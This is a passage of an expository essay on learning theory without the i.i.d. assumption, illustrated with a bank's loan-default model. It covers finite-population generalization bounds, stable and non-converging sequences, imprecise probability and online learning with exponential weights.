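A large capital is evidence that the order matters, but it doesn't measure how much harm this does. With enough data, a sceptic can become very rich from a change that hardly affects the model's error rate, so the bank should compare the error rates before and after the change as soon as it has outcomes.

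A departure from independent sampling may have a trivial cause, such as someone sorting the file by branch or joining two files end to end. If the bank picked its test loans at random from an archive, the margin of error still holds for that archive, but the bank no longer has a reason to apply it to next year's loans.

If the explanation isn't in the file, the bank can check when the capital began to grow and whether the p-values were too low or too high. It can also test income, loan size and the model's errors separately, splitting the starting capital among the tests to limit false alarms. Sudden growth starting in the month when the bank changed its lending criteria suggests a different remedy from short bursts throughout the record, which are more typical of loans that come in related groups. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which presents software for such tests, distinguishes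 between a single unusual case and a sustained run of low p-values, which is a sign that the process has changed.

Liu and colleagues list retraining, collecting more data and human review as possible responses to an alarm. Retraining helps if recent loans are a better guide to the next ones than the old loans were. The bank then needs new test cases from after the change. If the mix of borrowers has changed but borrowers of each type behave as before, the bank can reweight its old data. *WATCH* (2025) develops weighted martingales for monitoring in such cases. For related groups, the bank should keep the model and calculate its margin from the groups.

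The bank should not shuffle the file and test again. The shuffled loans would probably pass, but the margin would then apply only to a loan drawn at random from the old record.

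## Bounding the error on a finite population

When the bank asks how often its model will be wrong next year, it is asking about a particular set of loans, even though nobody can list them yet. In a paper for the FAccT 2026 conference, Höltgen and Williamson propose basing learning theory on sets like this. They replace the data-generating distribution with a finite population, which the training data divide into seen and unseen cases. The learner aims for a low error rate on the unseen cases. The bank can calculate this rate once the borrowers have repaid or defaulted, but waiting would never reveal $L(h)$, the error rate under an unknown distribution.

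### Two defaults among three borrowers

An obvious way to keep the usual theory is to define the distribution as the proportions in the whole population, past and future. Höltgen and Williamson have two objections to this.

Suppose only three borrowers among millions share a certain profile, with a very high income and everything else in their favor, and two of them happen to default. The proportion of defaults is then 2/3. Höltgen and Williamson doubt that anyone would call this the true probability of default for such borrowers, or refuse the next one a loan because of it. One more borrower with the same profile would change the proportion to 1/2 or 3/4. The proportion also depends on the period the population covers, since 20 years may include a few more such borrowers than 10.

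A defender of distributions can reply that 2/3 is just a poor estimate from three cases. The example counts against identifying the distribution with the population's proportions, but not against believing in an abstract distribution behind the population. Switching to a finite population doesn't avoid the problem by itself, because if every possible rule were allowed, the rule with the fewest errors on the whole population would predict default for all three borrowers. In either framework, a learner can avoid this by choosing from a restricted hypothesis class, such as one in which a higher income never counts against an applicant.

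The other objection is that a new loan can't be a draw from the whole population, because loans the bank has already seen don't come back. If the bank has seen half of a population of 20,000 loans, a rule that memorises those loans and is wrong on half of the others has an error rate of 25% on the whole population but 50% on the loans still to come. The objection matters most when the bank has seen a large part of the population. If it has seen only one loan in a hundred, the two error rates are 49.5% and 50%.

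### Counting splits

Suppose a rule is wrong about two of six loans. There are 20 ways to choose which three loans are seen. In 12 of these, one error is among the seen loans and one is among the unseen, so the two error rates are equal. In 4, both errors are among the seen loans, and in 4, both are among the unseen. These counts follow from combinatorics alone, so they hold whether or not anyone draws loans at random.

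In general, if a rule is wrong about $m$ of $N$ cases and $l$ of the cases are seen, the share of splits with exactly $s$ errors among the seen cases is

$$\binom{m}{s}\binom{N-m}{l-s} \bigg/ \binom{N}{l}.$$

For larger populations, nearly all splits divide the errors almost evenly. With 4,000 loans, 320 errors and half the loans seen, the error rates on the two halves differ by more than 3 percentage points in fewer than one split in 2,000.

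Vladimir Vapnik used this count in a 1982 book. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) describes a version of his setting in which the population consists of arbitrary points, with no assumption about where they came from. Only the choice of the training set is random. *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds* (Vorontsov, 2011) takes as an axiom that all splits are equally probable and defines the probability of an event as the fraction of splits in which it happens. Vorontsov's theory does not allow infinite sets or limits.

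The standard proof for i.i.d. data also includes this count, in the step that splits a pool of real and imaginary loans in half. That proof uses the i.i.d. assumption to make the splits equally probable. Höltgen and Williamson instead report the share of splits, without calling it a probability. They say they found no earlier result of exactly this kind, though someone may have published one.

### The theorem and its proof

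Their Theorem 3 concerns a population of $l$ seen and $k$ unseen cases and a hypothesis class of VC dimension $h$, the measure of the class's richness. Call a split bad if at least one rule in the class has error rates on the seen and unseen cases that differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If there are at least as many unseen cases as seen ones, and $l$ is greater than $2/\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{share of bad splits} < 9\,\frac{(2l)^h}{h!}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}.$$

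The theorem also bounds the gap between a rule's error on the seen cases and its error on the whole population. That bound has $\varepsilon^2 l\,(1/2 + l/k)^2$ in the exponent instead of $\varepsilon^2 l/4$. As the number of unseen cases grows, the two bounds converge to the one Vapnik proved for i.i.d. data.

The proof treats the population as an urn.

1. Take a bad split, and pick a rule whose error rate on the unseen cases is more than $\varepsilon$ above its error rate on the seen ones. (The opposite case works the same way.) Now draw $l$ of the unseen cases as a test set. In at least half of the possible draws, the rule's test error is less than $\varepsilon/2$ below its error on all the unseen cases, so it is still more than $\varepsilon/2$ above the training error. The share of bad splits is therefore at most twice the share of draws in which some rule's training and test errors differ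 by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Learning theorists call this step *symmetrisation*, because it replaces a comparison of unequal groups with a comparison of two groups of size $l$.
2. Fix the $2l$ cases in the training and test sets, and consider every way of dividing them in half. For a single rule, the error rates on the two halves differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in a share of at most $3e^{-\varepsilon^2 l/4}$ of the divisions.
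3. Two rules that give the $2l$ cases the same labels fail on exactly the same divisions, so it is enough to count labelings. A class of VC dimension $h$ can label $2l$ cases in fewer than $1.5\,(2l)^h/h!$ ways. Adding up the shares for all of these labelings, and doubling the result because of step 1, gives the factor $2 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 9$.

For the bank's 8,000 training loans and a VC dimension of 6, fewer than 5% of splits have a gap above about 17 percentage points, provided there are at least 8,000 unseen loans. The i.i.d. bound that Seldin proves gave 25 points. Vapnik's i.i.d. bound would also give 17, so the improvement comes from a tighter proof rather than from dropping the distribution.

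### From 167 to two in 100 million

Suppose the bank's rules compare a weighted sum of two attributes, such as income and debt, with a cut-off. These rules have a VC dimension of 3, and the bound on the share of splits with a gap above 10 percentage points is as follows.

| Seen loans | Bound on the share of bad splits |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 167 |
| 12,000 | 1.9 |
| 14,000 | 0.02 |
| 16,000 | 0.0002 |
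| 20,000 | 0.00000002 |

The bound is greater than 1 for 10,000 loans, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. For 20,000 loans, at most about 2 splits in 100 million are bad. The number of labelings grows with the cube of the number of loans, but the exponential factor shrinks much faster. The bound drops below 1 at about 12,300 loans, then falls by a factor of roughly ten with each additional thousand.

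A bound above 1 may reflect only the method of proof, and is not evidence that bad splits are common or that 10,000 loans are too few. If there are exactly 10,000 seen and 10,000 unseen loans, the test set in the proof consists of all the unseen loans, so step 1 is unnecessary. Steps 2 and 3 then apply to the full gap of 10 points instead of half of it, which makes the exponent four times as large and lowers the bound from 167 to about $2 \times 10^{-31}$.

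Bottou (2014) lists symmetrisation among the steps that make such bounds conservative. Adding up the labelings is another such step, because two debt-to-income cut-offs that disagree about a single loan fail on almost the same splits, and the sum counts those splits twice. The bank can therefore treat the table's entries as upper limits, but not as estimates of how often its own training would choose a rule that does much worse on unseen cases. Vorontsov's own bounds account for how similar the rules are and how many errors each one makes. For some simple families, including rules with a single cut-off, he obtains the exact share of splits in which the chosen rule does much worse on unseen cases.

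### The split that occurred

The theorem concerns the share of all possible splits, but the bank has only one. To conclude that its own error rates are close, the bank needs a reason to think its split is not one of the bad ones. Höltgen and Williamson explain that their measure only counts draws. They treat the equal probability of all draws as an additional assumption, which they describe as a notion of exchangeability. Under this assumption, the share becomes a probability.

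The theorem doesn't depend on probability, but the bank can rely on it only if every split is equally likely or there is some other reason to consider the split typical. This is hardest to justify for future loans, because the date determines which loans the bank has seen. Suppose the population is 40,000 loans. The first 20,000 come from before a recession, and 3% of them default. The other 20,000 come from during it, and 14% default. The rule "everyone repays" belongs to the class in the table, and its error rates on the two halves differ by 11 percentage points. According to the theorem, at most about 2 in 100 million splits have a gap above 10 points. The split by date is one of them, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

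Every seen loan is older than every unseen one, so the split is as uneven as possible with respect to time, and anything that changes with time will differ between the two groups. The bank never drew from the urn, so this split is not an unlucky draw, and it would be misleading to describe next year's loans as the balls that happened to remain.

Höltgen and Williamson use the urn to explain a 19th-century puzzle. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that a country's crime figures hardly changed from year to year, and he explained this with an abstract "average man". Höltgen and Williamson compare the average man with the data-generating distribution and suggest that neither is necessary, because most ways of cutting a long record of crimes and non-crimes in half produce halves with similar crime rates. That is correct, but Quetelet observed the regularity in splits by date, and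 counting the possible splits gives no reason to think that splits by date are typical. The stability of crime from year to year is an empirical fact that needs its own explanation, whether or not we assume a distribution.

Such facts can still support a prediction. A bank with ten years of records can train a model on the first year and test it on the second, then train on the first two and test on the third, and so on, which gives nine splits by date. If the error rates are close in all nine, the bank has some evidence that the error rate on the next split will be similar, though this evidence is much weaker than a share of 2 in 100 million would suggest.

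Höltgen and Williamson's own data show why this check matters. They trained models on 2014 data from the four biggest US states to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000, then tested them on each later year. Performance got worse every year. They used ten random subsets of the 2014 data, so an unlucky choice of training data probably doesn't explain the decline. One probable cause is that wages rise while the \$50,000 threshold stays fixed.

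### Whether a sample needs a lottery

Philosophers have argued about the same step in debates over the problem of induction. In 1947 Donald Williams proposed a solution, which David Stove later developed. Williams argued that most large samples roughly match their population, so any given large sample probably does too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, several critics replied that this argument works only if every sample was equally likely to be drawn.

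Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, reject this requirement. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red, they expect to pick a red one, whatever their method, unless they have reason to think it avoids red. Likewise, they think we can generalize from a sample that wasn't drawn at random, as long as we have no reason to think it unrepresentative. If they are right, Höltgen and Williamson's count could support a conclusion about the actual split without any assumption about how that split was made.

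But the bank has reason to think its split is unrepresentative, because default rates change with the economy. Campbell and Franklin accept that such knowledge overrides the argument. They also acknowledge that samples taken close together in space or time have sometimes misled people, mostly about animals and humans, and in such cases they would reduce their confidence "to some minor degree". That reduction may be enough for the color of ravens, but not for loans. Pollsters who know that suburbs vote differently can sample from each suburb, but a bank can't include next year's loans in its training data.

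The premise that most large samples match their populations is true across all samples of a given size, but counting combinations doesn't show that it holds within the much narrower group of samples that consist of the earliest cases, which includes the bank's. Campbell and Franklin would probably answer that we may ignore the narrower group unless we know something about it. This seems reasonable for a new material whose density doesn't depend on the date.

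According to the encyclopedia, a later step is more doubtful, even if the sample came from a lottery. The entry follows Ian Hacking in distinguishing a method that is usually right from a conclusion that is credible on each occasion. The fact that most samples match their population doesn't imply that, given a sample with an 8% error rate, the population's rate is probably near 8%. That also depends on how plausible the various error rates were beforehand. A bank that reports a 95% margin and a bank that counts splits both rely on a method that is usually right.

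Drawing the training sample by lottery justifies treating the split as typical for the list it was drawn from. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) develops methods for estimating totals for a finite population from a training sample drawn by a known random procedure. The estimates are unbiased even if the model describes the population poorly, because the random procedure alone justifies the inference. This is the strongest form of the finite-population approach, but it applies only to the archive of old loans, not to next year's loans.

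### Which years to train on

Höltgen and Williamson also tested how far a person's predicted "probability" depends on choices that developers seldom discuss. They used the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and again predicted whether people earn more than \$50,000.

Höltgen and Williamson trained models in pairs. One model in each pair learned from 2017 data only, and its partner learned from 2014 to 2017 data that included all the first model's records. The models used either logistic regression, which calculates a probability from a weighted sum of attributes, or gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. They tried three versions of gradient boosting, ranging from 100 small trees to 500 larger ones.

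The choice of years barely affected accuracy, but roughly 10% of individual predictions shifted by at least 10%. A shift that large could decide whether a bank grants a loan to an applicant near its cut-off, and the bank couldn't use accuracy to show which set of years was right.

The experiment shows that good average accuracy is poor evidence for a model's prediction for one person. It doesn't prove that there are no true probabilities. Someone who believes in them can say that the distribution changed between 2014 and 2017, or that both models are imperfect approximations. The partner model also had more data, which may account for part of the shift. Höltgen and Williamson cite similar findings by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun on credit default, rearrest and medical diagnosis, where models of the same type with nearly the same average performance often differed by 20 to 40 percentage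 points in their predictions for individuals.

### The case for keeping distributions

Assuming a distribution makes the mathematics easier, because the probabilities of i.i.d. data multiply. In a finite population, every error among the seen cases is one fewer among the unseen, so proofs have to account for the dependence between the two error rates. In *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications*, Yang (2026) proved a type of bound for finite populations that i.i.d. theory already had, but needed a new inequality based on repeatedly swapping one seen case with one unseen case.

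Yang's result also supports Höltgen and Williamson's claim that little is lost by the change. When some rule in the class makes no errors at all, and there are at least as many unseen cases as seen ones, the error on the unseen cases of a rule that fits the training data perfectly is at most about

$$\frac{d \ln(em/d)}{m},$$

times a constant, where $m$ is the number of seen cases, $d$ the VC dimension and $e \approx 2.72$. The standard i.i.d. bound has the same form. Both shrink almost in proportion to $1/m$, much faster than the gap in Theorem 3, which shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{l}$. But Yang assumes a random split with all choices equally probable, so this finite-population theory keeps the assumption that Höltgen and Williamson treat as optional.

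An analyst who assumes a distribution also doesn't have to define a population. The bank can publish an error rate without stating how many loans it will make or when it will stop counting. This is harmless for gambling devices and random number generators, which Höltgen and Williamson exempt from their criticism. They object to it when the data are about people, because a developer can then leave out the period, place and group to which a claim applies.

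Höltgen and Williamson reply to those who defend the distribution as a useful idealisation that one still has to know how a model is wrong to anticipate when it will fail. They argue that talk of true probabilities in social settings makes predictions look objective, and they see no benefit apart from convention that makes up for this. They also think such talk can direct attention to the wrong remedies. A study of a Wisconsin program to prevent high school dropout found more promise in overcoming differences between school districts than in identifying individual students at risk. Someone who thinks each student has a true risk may put too much effort into predicting it.

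This reply is convincing about the probabilities that models assign to individuals, but less convincing about error rates. Under one framework, the bank assumes that next year's loans come from the same distribution as the old ones. Under the other, it assumes that the split between old and new loans is typical. Both assumptions will be wrong if there is a recession.

The second bank has one advantage, because it can later measure how wrong it was. Once the new loans have been repaid or have defaulted, the bank can use Meng's formula to calculate the exact correlation between whether a loan was in its data and whether it predicted that loan's outcome wrongly. The first bank would have to describe the same failure as a change from one unobserved distribution to another.

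Höltgen and Williamson call for research into where else it is harmless to assume a data-generating distribution. They suggest that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless in language modelling, but they warn about the treatment of dialects.

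## Learning from a single sequence, with or without stable frequencies

The words in a text are not independent draws, since each one depends on the words before it. Any stability in a language comes from each word and phrase recurring at about the same rate over the long run. This suggests assuming only that averages along the sequence converge, which is weaker than assuming i.i.d. data and is the first of von Mises's two conditions on a collective. A fair amount of learning theory still holds under that assumption alone, but it no longer specifies how many examples are enough.

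### Stable sequences

Morvai, Kulkarni and Nobel (1999), in *Regression Estimation from an Individual Stable Sequence*, study a single fixed sequence of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. For the bank, $x_i$ could be the ratio of debt to income on loan $i$, and $y_i$ could be 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. The sequence is *stable* if two averages converge for every interval $A$ of ratios, including single points:

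$$\frac{\#\{i \le n : x_i \in A\}}{n} \to \mu(A), \qquad \frac{\#\{i \le n : x_i \in A,\ y_i = 1\}}{n} \to \int_A m(x)\,\mu(dx).$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution, and $m(x)$ is the long-run default rate among loans with ratio $x$. We can use $\mu$ for many of the same purposes as a data-generating distribution, but it only summarises the sequence's long-run frequencies, so we don't have to assume that the loans were drawn from it.

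Stability doesn't require independence. The sequence 010101... is stable. So is the sequence produced by picking one of two biased coins at random and tossing it forever, since the frequency of heads settles at 0.9 or 0.1. More generally, Morvai and colleagues show that a stationary process, one whose probabilities stay the same over time, produces a stable sequence with probability one.

This is enough for the simplest kind of learning. The rule "predict default if debt exceeds $t$ times income" is wrong about loans that default with a debt-to-income ratio of at most $t$ and loans that are repaid with a higher one. The share of loans in each group is an average over an interval of ratios, so the error rate of every such rule converges. The error rates also converge uniformly across cut-offs, because one can choose a finite number of cut-offs with a small share of loans between neighbors,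 and the error rate of any other cut-off is then close to that of its neighbors. On every stable sequence, the long-run error rate of the rule with the fewest errors so far therefore approaches the lowest in the class.

A finite VC dimension is not enough in general. Suppose 10% of loans default in the long run, and the bank chooses among rules that predict repayment up to loan number $k$ and default after that. This class has VC dimension 1, and each rule's error rate converges to 90%. But after any number of loans, a rule with $k$ beyond the latest loan has a training error of about 10%. This can't happen with i.i.d. data, because the loan numbers couldn't keep rising.

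### Estimating the default rate at each ratio

Morvai and colleagues want to estimate the whole curve $m(x)$. They divide the scale of ratios into cells and calculate the share of defaults in each. Narrower cells can follow the curve more closely but contain fewer loans. With i.i.d. data, a statistician can calculate how quickly to narrow the cells as the data grow. This can't be calculated for a stable sequence, because its averages may converge arbitrarily slowly.

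Morvai and colleagues also require a bound, known before seeing the data, on the curve's *total variation*, the sum of all its rises and falls. A default rate that climbs from 2% to 20% and then drops to 15% has a total variation of 23 percentage points. The procedure halves the width of the cells only when the estimated curve's variation is less than four times the bound. They prove that the estimate always meets this condition eventually, and that its average squared error tends to zero. A bank that is sure the default rate never falls as debt rises can use a bound of 100 percentage points, since the rate can't rise by more than that in total.

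Without a bound on the variation, no procedure works on every stable sequence whose curve has finite variation. Morvai and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any given procedure, a sequence on which it fails.

1. In the opening phase, every borrower with a ratio below 1/2 defaults and nobody else does. A procedure that works must eventually report something close to this pattern.
2. The pattern then changes to four stripes, with defaults between 0 and 1/4 and between 1/2 and 3/4. This phase lasts until the procedure reports the new pattern and the earlier loans hardly affect the averages.
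3. The number of stripes keeps doubling in the same way.

As the stripes get finer, about half the loans in any fixed interval default. The complete sequence is therefore stable, with a default rate of 1/2 at every ratio. But the procedure's estimate keeps changing from one striped pattern to another. Someone who knew that the variation was at most 1 could have ruled out the pattern with four stripes, which has a variation of 3.

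*Density estimation from an individual numerical sequence* (Nobel, Morvai and Kulkarni, 1998) had already shown the same for densities, which describe how common each value of $x$ is. A density can be estimated if a bound on its variation is known, but in general not otherwise. Estimation from a stable sequence therefore still requires prior assumptions, though a loan officer can more easily judge how much default rates might vary with debt than whether the data are independent.

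### Why no sample size is enough

In *Learning from dependent observations*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2007) prove a similar result for support vector machines. A support vector machine fits a function to the training data while penalizing complexity, and a number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This weight must shrink as the amount of data grows, but not too quickly.

Their theorem covers any process that satisfies a law of large numbers, meaning that the frequency of every event converges to a constant. The observations may be dependent and may have different distributions. For each such process, some schedule for shrinking $\lambda$ brings the machine's long-run loss down to the lowest achievable level. But the right schedule depends on the process, which the bank doesn't know.

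The bank also can't learn the schedule from its data. Steinwart and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Andrew Nobel that no learning method succeeds on all stationary ergodic processes. *Ergodic* means, roughly, that every run of the process has the same long-run averages, which excludes the choice between two coins. The theorem holds even when each case has a single numerical attribute and one of two labels. Steinwart and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the lack of a single rate of convergence for all processes that obey a law of large numbers.

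The bank's margin of 3 percentage points was a claim about how quickly its model's error rate converges. If the bank assumes only that the rate converges, neither 2,000 test loans nor 2 million give it a margin. Morvai and colleagues note that adding any finite number of cases to the start of a sequence doesn't change its limits, so the error rate on all the loans the bank has seen could be far from the long-run rate.

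To calculate an effective sample size, the bank has to assume something about how quickly dependence fades. Suppose the correlation between the scores of neighboring loans is 0.9, between loans two places apart 0.81, with each further place multiplying it by 0.9. The variance of the average is then about 19 times what it would be under independence, so 2,000 loans provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. Steinwart and colleagues also show that if dependence fades at a known minimum rate, one can fix a schedule for $\lambda$ in advance. But the bank can't learn how long the effects of a good year last from 2,000 loans made in a single good year, so this assumption also has to rest on knowledge of lending.

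### When learning is possible at all

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks instead what any learner must assume. A fixed but unknown function determines the label of every case, and the learner sees the labels of the first $n$ cases. Whatever the function is, the learner's long-run error rate on later cases must tend to zero as $n$ grows.

The answer is a condition on how often new kinds of cases appear. Divide the possible cases into kinds, possibly infinitely many, in any way. With probability one,

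$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\, \limsup_{T \to \infty}\, \frac{\#\{t \le T : \text{no case of the same kind as } x_t \text{ is among } x_1, \ldots, x_n\}}{T} = 0.$$

The inner limit is the highest value that the running share of unfamiliar cases keeps returning to. Hanneke proves that learning is possible exactly when this share tends to zero for every such division.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose unfamiliar kinds always make up 20% of later cases, and someone labels each kind by tossing a coin. The learner can only guess the labels of kinds it hasn't seen, so its error rate stays at 10% or more on average. If the only information about a loan is its number, every loan is a new kind, and nothing the bank learns about earlier loans helps it predict later ones.

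All processes with stable frequencies satisfy the condition, but so do some whose frequencies never settle. One of Hanneke's examples has only two possible cases, which alternate in blocks, each three times as long as the last. The running share of each case keeps swinging between about one quarter and three quarters, but a learner that has seen both cases once knows every later label.

Hanneke also proves that when cases can take a continuous range of values, no method that stops learning after the labeled data can succeed on every process where learning is possible. A method that keeps adjusting to later cases, without seeing their labels, can succeed on all of these processes. This suits the bank, because new applications arrive every day but their outcomes take years. Hanneke points out that very few commonly used methods adjust in this way.

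These results have limited application to loans because they require borrowers with identical files to have the same outcome, and they allow a recession to change who applies but not how a file relates to default. They don't contradict Nobel's theorem because that theorem allows identical cases to have different labels and doesn't let the learner use later cases. Hanneke shows that when there are infinitely many possible cases, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process satisfies the condition, so the bank would have to assume that it does.

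### Frequencies that never settle

A learner doesn't need stable frequencies if the case determines the label. But a bank needs them to quote a default rate, because without them there may be no long-run rate.

In the earlier loan sequence, blocks of defaults and repaid loans alternate and double in length, starting with a single default. After 63 loans there are 21 defaults, so the running frequency of defaults is 1/3. The next 64 loans all default, which raises the frequency to 85/127, or about 2/3. Then 128 borrowers repay, and the frequency returns to 1/3. Each additional loan changes the frequency by less and less, so on every swing it passes close to every value in between. The values from 1/3 to 2/3 are the *limit points* of the running frequency, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to each of them infinitely often.

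Von Mises would say that this sequence has no probability of default. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023), in *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*, instead keep the whole set of limit points. After every loan, the frequencies so far form a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. The distributions to which the sequence keeps returning describe its long-run behavior, and the largest and smallest values they give to an event $A$ are its *upper* and *lower probability*:

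$$\overline{P}(A) = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{\#\{i \le n : A \text{ occurs}\}}{n}, \qquad \underline{P}(A) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\#\{i \le n : A \text{ occurs}\}}{n}.$$

In the block sequence, default has an upper probability of 2/3 and a lower probability of 1/3. If the frequency converges, both equal the ordinary probability. Every event in every sequence has an upper and a lower probability, which answers the old objection that a frequency theory cannot be applied when the frequency has no limit.

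The same construction works for losses, using running averages instead of frequencies. The resulting upper values obey the rules that Peter Walley set out in 1991 for people whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. Fröhlich and colleagues also prove a converse for cases with finitely many possible outcomes. For any upper values that obey Walley's rules, they construct a sequence whose running averages produce exactly those values.

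### Deciding with two numbers

In Walley's theory, the upper value of an uncertain loss is the lowest payment for which someone should be willing to take it on. The lower value is the most they should pay to get rid of it. Suppose each default costs \$3,000. In the block sequence, the upper value is then \$2,000 per loan and the lower value \$1,000, so an insurer should charge at least \$2,000 per loan to cover defaults, and the bank should pay at most \$1,000 for the cover. At prices in between, the theory doesn't recommend the deal to either of them.

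The table shows the insurer's balance at two prices.

| Loans so far | Defaults so far | Balance at \$1,500 per loan | Balance at \$2,000 per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | +\$31,500 | +\$63,000 |
| 127 | 85 | −\$64,500 | −\$1,000 |
| 255 | 85 | +\$127,500 | +\$255,000 |
| 511 | 341 | −\$256,500 | −\$1,000 |

An insurer that charges \$1,500, the midpoint, repeatedly makes a profit and then a loss about twice as large, and will eventually go bankrupt unless its reserves are unlimited. If it charges \$2,000, it is never more than \$1,000 in debt.

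A bank can compare prediction models in the same way. Suppose good and bad periods alternate in blocks of doubling length. One model is wrong about 8% of loans in good periods and 14% in bad ones, and a second is wrong about 10% and 11%. The first model's running error rate swings between 10% and 12%, while the second's stays between 10.3% and 10.7%. A cautious bank that wants to limit its worst long-run average should pick the second model. A bank that could tolerate long bad stretches might reasonably pick the first, since it has a slightly lower running error rate at the end of each good period.

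Ordinary economic cycles don't produce this behavior. If good and bad periods each last for 10,000 loans, each new period is a smaller share of the record, and the running error rates converge to 11% and 10.5%. Running averages keep swinging only if the periods grow roughly in proportion to everything that came before. A bank whose default rate rises and falls once a decade would therefore have a precise long-run probability and still not know what to expect next year. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) distinguishes irregularity in the overall averages from local irregularity, and the bank's difficulty is mostly local.

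### Limits that nobody can observe

Critics objected to von Mises that finite data never reveal a limit, and the same objection applies to all these results. *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* describes an imaginary coin that lands heads half the time for its first $10^{10^{100}}$ years and a quarter of the time after that. If a probability is a limiting frequency, this coin's probability of heads has always been 1/4, although no one could ever have used that number.

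Von Mises defended limiting frequencies as the kind of idealisation that every science uses. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) endorses Bruno de Finetti's reply that a physical theory could in principle make exact predictions if it included enough detail, whereas probability theory allows large deviations from its predictions even at its best. An observed frequency can be far from the limiting frequency without contradicting it, but a planet far from its predicted position contradicts the theory of its orbit.

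Fröhlich and colleagues accept that finite data can never refute convergence, which they call "a matter of faith". They treat convergence as an idealisation of frequencies that are roughly stable in a finite record, and divergence as an idealisation of frequencies that aren't, so the choice between them depends on which suits the data. They cite experiments collected by Igor Gorban in which frequencies kept fluctuating over very long periods of observation. Vervoort considers the stabilisation of frequencies under suitable conditions one of the best-supported facts of science. But a bank can't keep the conditions in the economy fixed, so the two positions are closer than they seem.

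This reply shows that assuming divergence is no stranger than assuming convergence, but it doesn't give a way to estimate an upper or lower probability from 2,000 loans. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes a method that Walley and Terrence Fine proposed in 1982. Their method estimates the lower probability as the smallest running frequency after some starting point, which moves later as the record grows. We can estimate the upper probability in the same way from the largest running frequency. For the first 1,023 loans of the block sequence, starting at loan 100, this gives the correct values, 33% and 67%. With 1,000 loans and a start at loan 600, we get 34% and 57%, because loans 600 to 1,000 contain only part of a swing.

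Walley and Fine prove that their estimate succeeds in the long run, but the proof assumes that the repetitions are i.i.d., in a sense adapted to lower probabilities. Guaranteeing the estimate therefore still requires an independence assumption. Fröhlich and colleagues compare von Mises's selection rules to the i.i.d. assumption because both make inference from finite data possible. They leave the selection rules out because their theory deals only with infinite sequences. A bank can still report the highest and lowest running error rates in its records, but the theory provides no margin of error for either figure.

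## Predicting when nothing is assumed about the data

A bank can get a margin of error for its predictions without assuming that its loans are independent, or even that default rates eventually stabilize. The margin limits how much more often the bank is wrong than the best of a list of rival predictors on the same loans, not how often it is wrong overall. *Online learning*, the branch of learning theory that studies such margins, treats the data as a single arbitrary sequence. The bank predicts each loan's outcome, sees what happens, and may revise its method before the next loan.

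### Why the guarantees are comparative

Suppose the bank uses a computer program to predict "default" or "repay" from the record so far. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it and write down the opposite of each prediction as the outcome. The result is a possible sequence of outcomes on which the bank is wrong every time. So no such program can guarantee an error rate below 100% on every sequence.

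Online learning compares the bank with a list of *experts* instead. An expert can be a person, a model or a simple rule. The bank's *regret* after $T$ rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the expert who turns out to be best:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\text{bank}) - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is 1 for a wrong prediction in round $t$ and 0 for a right one.

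Even low regret is impossible for a program whose predictions an opponent can work out in advance. Take two experts, one who always predicts default and one who always predicts repayment. On the sequence that contradicts the bank every time, the bank makes $T$ errors, but one of the experts makes at most $T/2$. The bank can avoid this by choosing its predictions partly at random, so that an opponent who has the program still can't foresee today's prediction. *List Online Classification* (2023) notes that learners must be randomised in this setting, where there may be no perfect expert. The randomness comes from the bank's own random number generator, which can be inspected, so the bank doesn't have to assume that the loans are random.

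### Weighting experts by their record

The standard method is *Hedge*, also known as exponential weights. Each of $K$ experts has the weight $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the number of errors the expert has made so far and $\eta$ is a positive learning rate. In each round the bank picks an expert with probability proportional to weight and copies that expert's prediction. If $\eta$ is 0.06, an expert with 10 more errors than another has just over half the other's weight, and an expert with 100 more errors has about 1/400 of it.

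The proof that this works follows the sum of the weights, $W$, which starts at $K$. In each round every weight shrinks by the factor $e^{-\eta \ell}$, so $W$ shrinks by the average of these factors under the bank's own probabilities. The inequality for a single score in Hoeffding's proof limits that average. If $\bar\ell_t$ is the bank's expected loss in round $t$, the average is at most $e^{-\eta \bar\ell_t + \eta^2/8}$. Multiplying over all rounds gives

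$$W_T \le K e^{-\eta \hat{L} + \eta^2 T/8},$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the bank's total expected loss. But $W_T$ is at least the weight of the best expert, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Taking logarithms of both and rearranging,

$$\hat{L} - L^* \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this form of the bound from the 2006 textbook by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the minimum is about 152, or 1.5 errors per 100 loans. If the best expert is wrong on 8% of the loans, the bank's expected error rate is at most about 9.5%.

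This proof averages only over the bank's random choice within a single round, so the loans can depend on one another in any way. The bank's actual number of errors can differ from the expected number only because of its own random choices. If the sequence of loans is fixed in advance, the actual number exceeds the expected number by more than 122 with probability at most 5%.

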